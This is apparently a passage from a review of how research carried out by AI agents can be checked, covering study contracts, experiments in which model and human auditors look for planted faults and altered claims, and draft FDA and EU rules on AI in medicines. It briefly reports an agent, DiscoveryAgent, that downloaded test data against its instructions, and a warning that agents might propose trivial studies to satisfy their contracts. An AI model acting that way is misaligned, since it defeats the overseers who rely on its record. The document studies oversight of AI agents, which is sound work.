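- Every expected run must have a recorded outcome. If the plan lists 24 runs and 20 succeed, the record must account for the other four, and a retry does not count as a new run.
- A claim cannot go beyond its evidence. Without a test at an outside site, for example, the report cannot claim that a method works at several sites.
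- Only a person whose identity the system has confirmed can approve the plan, waive a requirement, authorise the use of data or release the report. A "yes" in a chat does not count.

Missing runs can distort a comparison, as an invented example shows. An agent tests an old and a new method on the same 12 datasets, 24 runs in all. The old method finishes all 12 with an average score of 78. The new one crashes on the four hardest datasets and averages 82 on the other eight, so it looks four points better. But the old method averaged 83 on those eight and 68 on the hardest four, so the new method is one point worse on the datasets both completed. The 20 reported scores can all be correct, so a reader needs the list of 24 expected runs to see that four are missing.

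The contract also has to specify which edits are harmless. Changing a file path normally is harmless, but changing the batch size (the number of examples a model processes at once during training) may alter the result, even though it can look like a technical adjustment. Waks and Glocker propose that each contract state whether the agent may change the batch size.

Some departures from a plan cannot be detected from the output alone. Suppose two agents submit identical files with results from three random seeds, but one agent's plan required three seeds and the other's required ten. A verifier that checks only the files cannot tell which agent departed from its plan.

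To illustrate this limit, Waks and Glocker wrote eight sound study packages and made a faulty copy of each. Eighteen models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic judged all 16 packages one at a time, without the approved plan. Waks and Glocker instructed the models to abstain if a package did not contain enough information.

| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, of 18 |
|---|---|
| Digests of the approved and executed versions differ | 18 |
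| Compared methods have unequal seeds or training budgets | 17 |
| A claim about outside use rests on internal tests | 17 |
| The list of files for rebuilding the study is incomplete | 17 |
| The executed workload differs from the approved one | 16 |
| A file does not match its recorded digest | 16 |
| The package does not state how the data were split | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

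The models flagged 101 of 108 cases of the first six faults, which leave visible contradictions in the package, but only 3 of 36 cases of the last two, where something is missing. They never passed a faulty package as sound. In the 40 faulty cases they did not flag, they abstained 32 times and failed to return a usable answer eight times. An abstention did not indicate a fault, because the models also abstained on 63 of the 144 judgments of sound packages.

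A fixed program caught all eight faults and flagged none of the sound packages. The program was given the approved study and a rule written for each fault, so the comparison does not show that fixed programs are better than models. Waks and Glocker acknowledge this and propose a test that gives both the same information. The comparison also used only eight pairs, and the same researchers wrote the faults and the rules, so it does not show how contracts would work in ordinary research.

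Waks and Glocker do not quantify the burden, which would probably fall mainly on the people who have to specify a study in detail, approve it and review later changes. To go beyond the approved changes, an agent must get an amendment or label its work as exploratory. The software is unfinished. In one audit it refused 11 of 14 unauthorised actions, but the audit never reached the other three. The feature that blocks the release of unsupported claims is still a prototype. Waks and Glocker also warn that an agent rewarded for claims that satisfy its contract could propose trivial studies.

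### Whether an organised record helps an auditor

A record is useful only if an auditor can find the relevant part of it. Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DiscoveryAgent* with three systems that had built programs to classify variable stars: their own DiscoveryAgent, an AI research system called Kosmos, and a coding agent working in a loop. DiscoveryAgent saves each question with its answer and a copy of the code, and summarises its findings after each round. Kosmos left 50 bundles of notebooks, transcripts and other files, while the coding agent left one large working folder.

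Queen and colleagues took 50 claims from each system's final report and altered 25 to make the results look better. They repeated this with five different selections of claims. An AI auditor then had to find the altered claims by comparing the report with the system's record.

They scored the auditor with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

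An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.965 with DiscoveryAgent's record. If its precision and recall were equal, it found about 24 of the 25 altered claims and wrongly flagged about one. It scored lower with the other two records, and the gap widened when the auditor ran on the weaker models GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna.

Without any record to consult, the Sol auditor scored 0.268 for DiscoveryAgent, 0.135 for Kosmos and 0.315 for the coding agent. Flagging all 50 claims would have scored 0.67, so the auditor must have missed most of the altered claims. This is strong evidence that reading only the report is a poor way to find numbers that differ from the underlying work.

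Auditors missed some errors because the records were disorganised. One altered Kosmos report gave the share of stars with data in a certain colour band as 58.7% instead of 44.3%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the true figure was in a separate file that the summary they consulted pointed to. Queen and colleagues also removed a warning from the coding agent's report that the agent had used the same validation data to choose a model and to evaluate it. All three auditors missed the change because the evidence was scattered across separate experiments.

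The results come from one research task, and Queen and colleagues designed the record that did best. The claims also differed between systems, although DiscoveryAgent kept its lead after adjustments for the difficulty and type of error. More fundamentally, the test treats the record as correct. If a system had calculated a number wrongly and reported it faithfully, the auditor would have found no discrepancy. CrossAudit's fixed checks had the same weakness when a wrong value appeared in every file.

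Queen and colleagues also gave eight people an hour to find planted errors in an AI-written paper. Four had the paper and its code, and the other four also had the full record and an AI auditor. The group with the auditor found an average of 3.5 planted errors per person, compared with 0.25 for the other group. The 14-fold difference is a rough estimate, because the group without the auditor found only one planted error in total. The experiment also cannot separate the benefit of the record from that of the auditor.

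In one case, an auditor used the record to trace some stored predictions to test data that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded against its instructions. Queen and colleagues identified the round in which the download happened, restored the last version from before it and continued with stricter controls on internet access. Without saved versions, they might have had to start again.

### Rules for medicines

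Regulators decide how much evidence a company must provide when an error could harm patients. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration published draft guidance on AI that produces information for decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Under the draft, a company would define the question and the AI's role in answering it, then judge the risk based on how much the AI influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The company would then plan tests to match that risk and document the results, including any departures from the plan.

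An agent's analysis of clinical trial data could fall within this scope if a company used it to support a drug application. The draft excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover the same agent's search for new compounds. The draft sets no separate rules for agents.

The European Union's draft Annex 22 covers AI in medicine manufacturing. It received about 1,300 comments during public consultation, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA, 2026) was revising it in February. It was still a draft in early November. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026) of a June meeting give early 2027 as the expected publication date.

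The draft covers uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only models that do not change in use and always give the same output for the same input. Large language models "should not be used" for these critical tasks. In less critical work, qualified people would have to check that the output of generative AI suits its purpose. The exclusion may change, because the consultation suggested support for allowing such models and EMA then held a workshop in the summer of 2026.

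The draft Annex 22 does not cover most agent-run research. It would cover an agent analysing data to decide whether a batch of medicine was safe to sell, and would rule out using a language model for that task. EMA is also preparing guidance on AI in clinical development, which should be more relevant to research, and plans a workshop on it for early 2027.

A silent error can persist even when a person approves every output. The consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an example in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. A drug company used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each rating. Each one looked plausible by itself, but a comparison of months of ratings showed that one site had never received a "high". The tool's training data came from a factory that made sterile products, but this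 site did packaging, and some of its problems should have been rated high-risk.

If a company tests a model less because a person makes the final decision, the Annex 22 draft would require it to monitor that person's training and consistency. The company might also have to record its review of every output. Someone could then use these records to compare ratings across sites.

The table lists what each standard or record can establish when people use it properly, and what it leaves unproved.

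| Standard or record | What it shows | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data and code | Whether the code gives the published numbers | That the method and the original data are sound |
| Recorded software environment | Which versions produced the result | That the result holds with other versions |
| Reproducibility checklist | What the authors say they did | That they did it |
| Preregistered plan | What the researchers planned, and when they deposited the plan | That the plan was good and the code carried it out |
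| Full record of a run | Which decisions, data and model led to the result | That another run would agree |
| PROV links | Which run and data a number came from | That the run calculated the right thing |
| EviBound | That a finished run left the required evidence | That the evidence is correct and the contract demanding enough |
| Study contract | Whether the work matches the approved study | That the approved study answers the question well |
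| Audit of an organised record | Whether the report matches the record | That the recorded results are right |
| FDA draft guidance | Why a company considers an AI model credible for a particular use | That the model is reliable in other uses |
| Draft Annex 22 | Whether a model meets set criteria for a manufacturing task | That agent-run research is sound, which is outside its scope |
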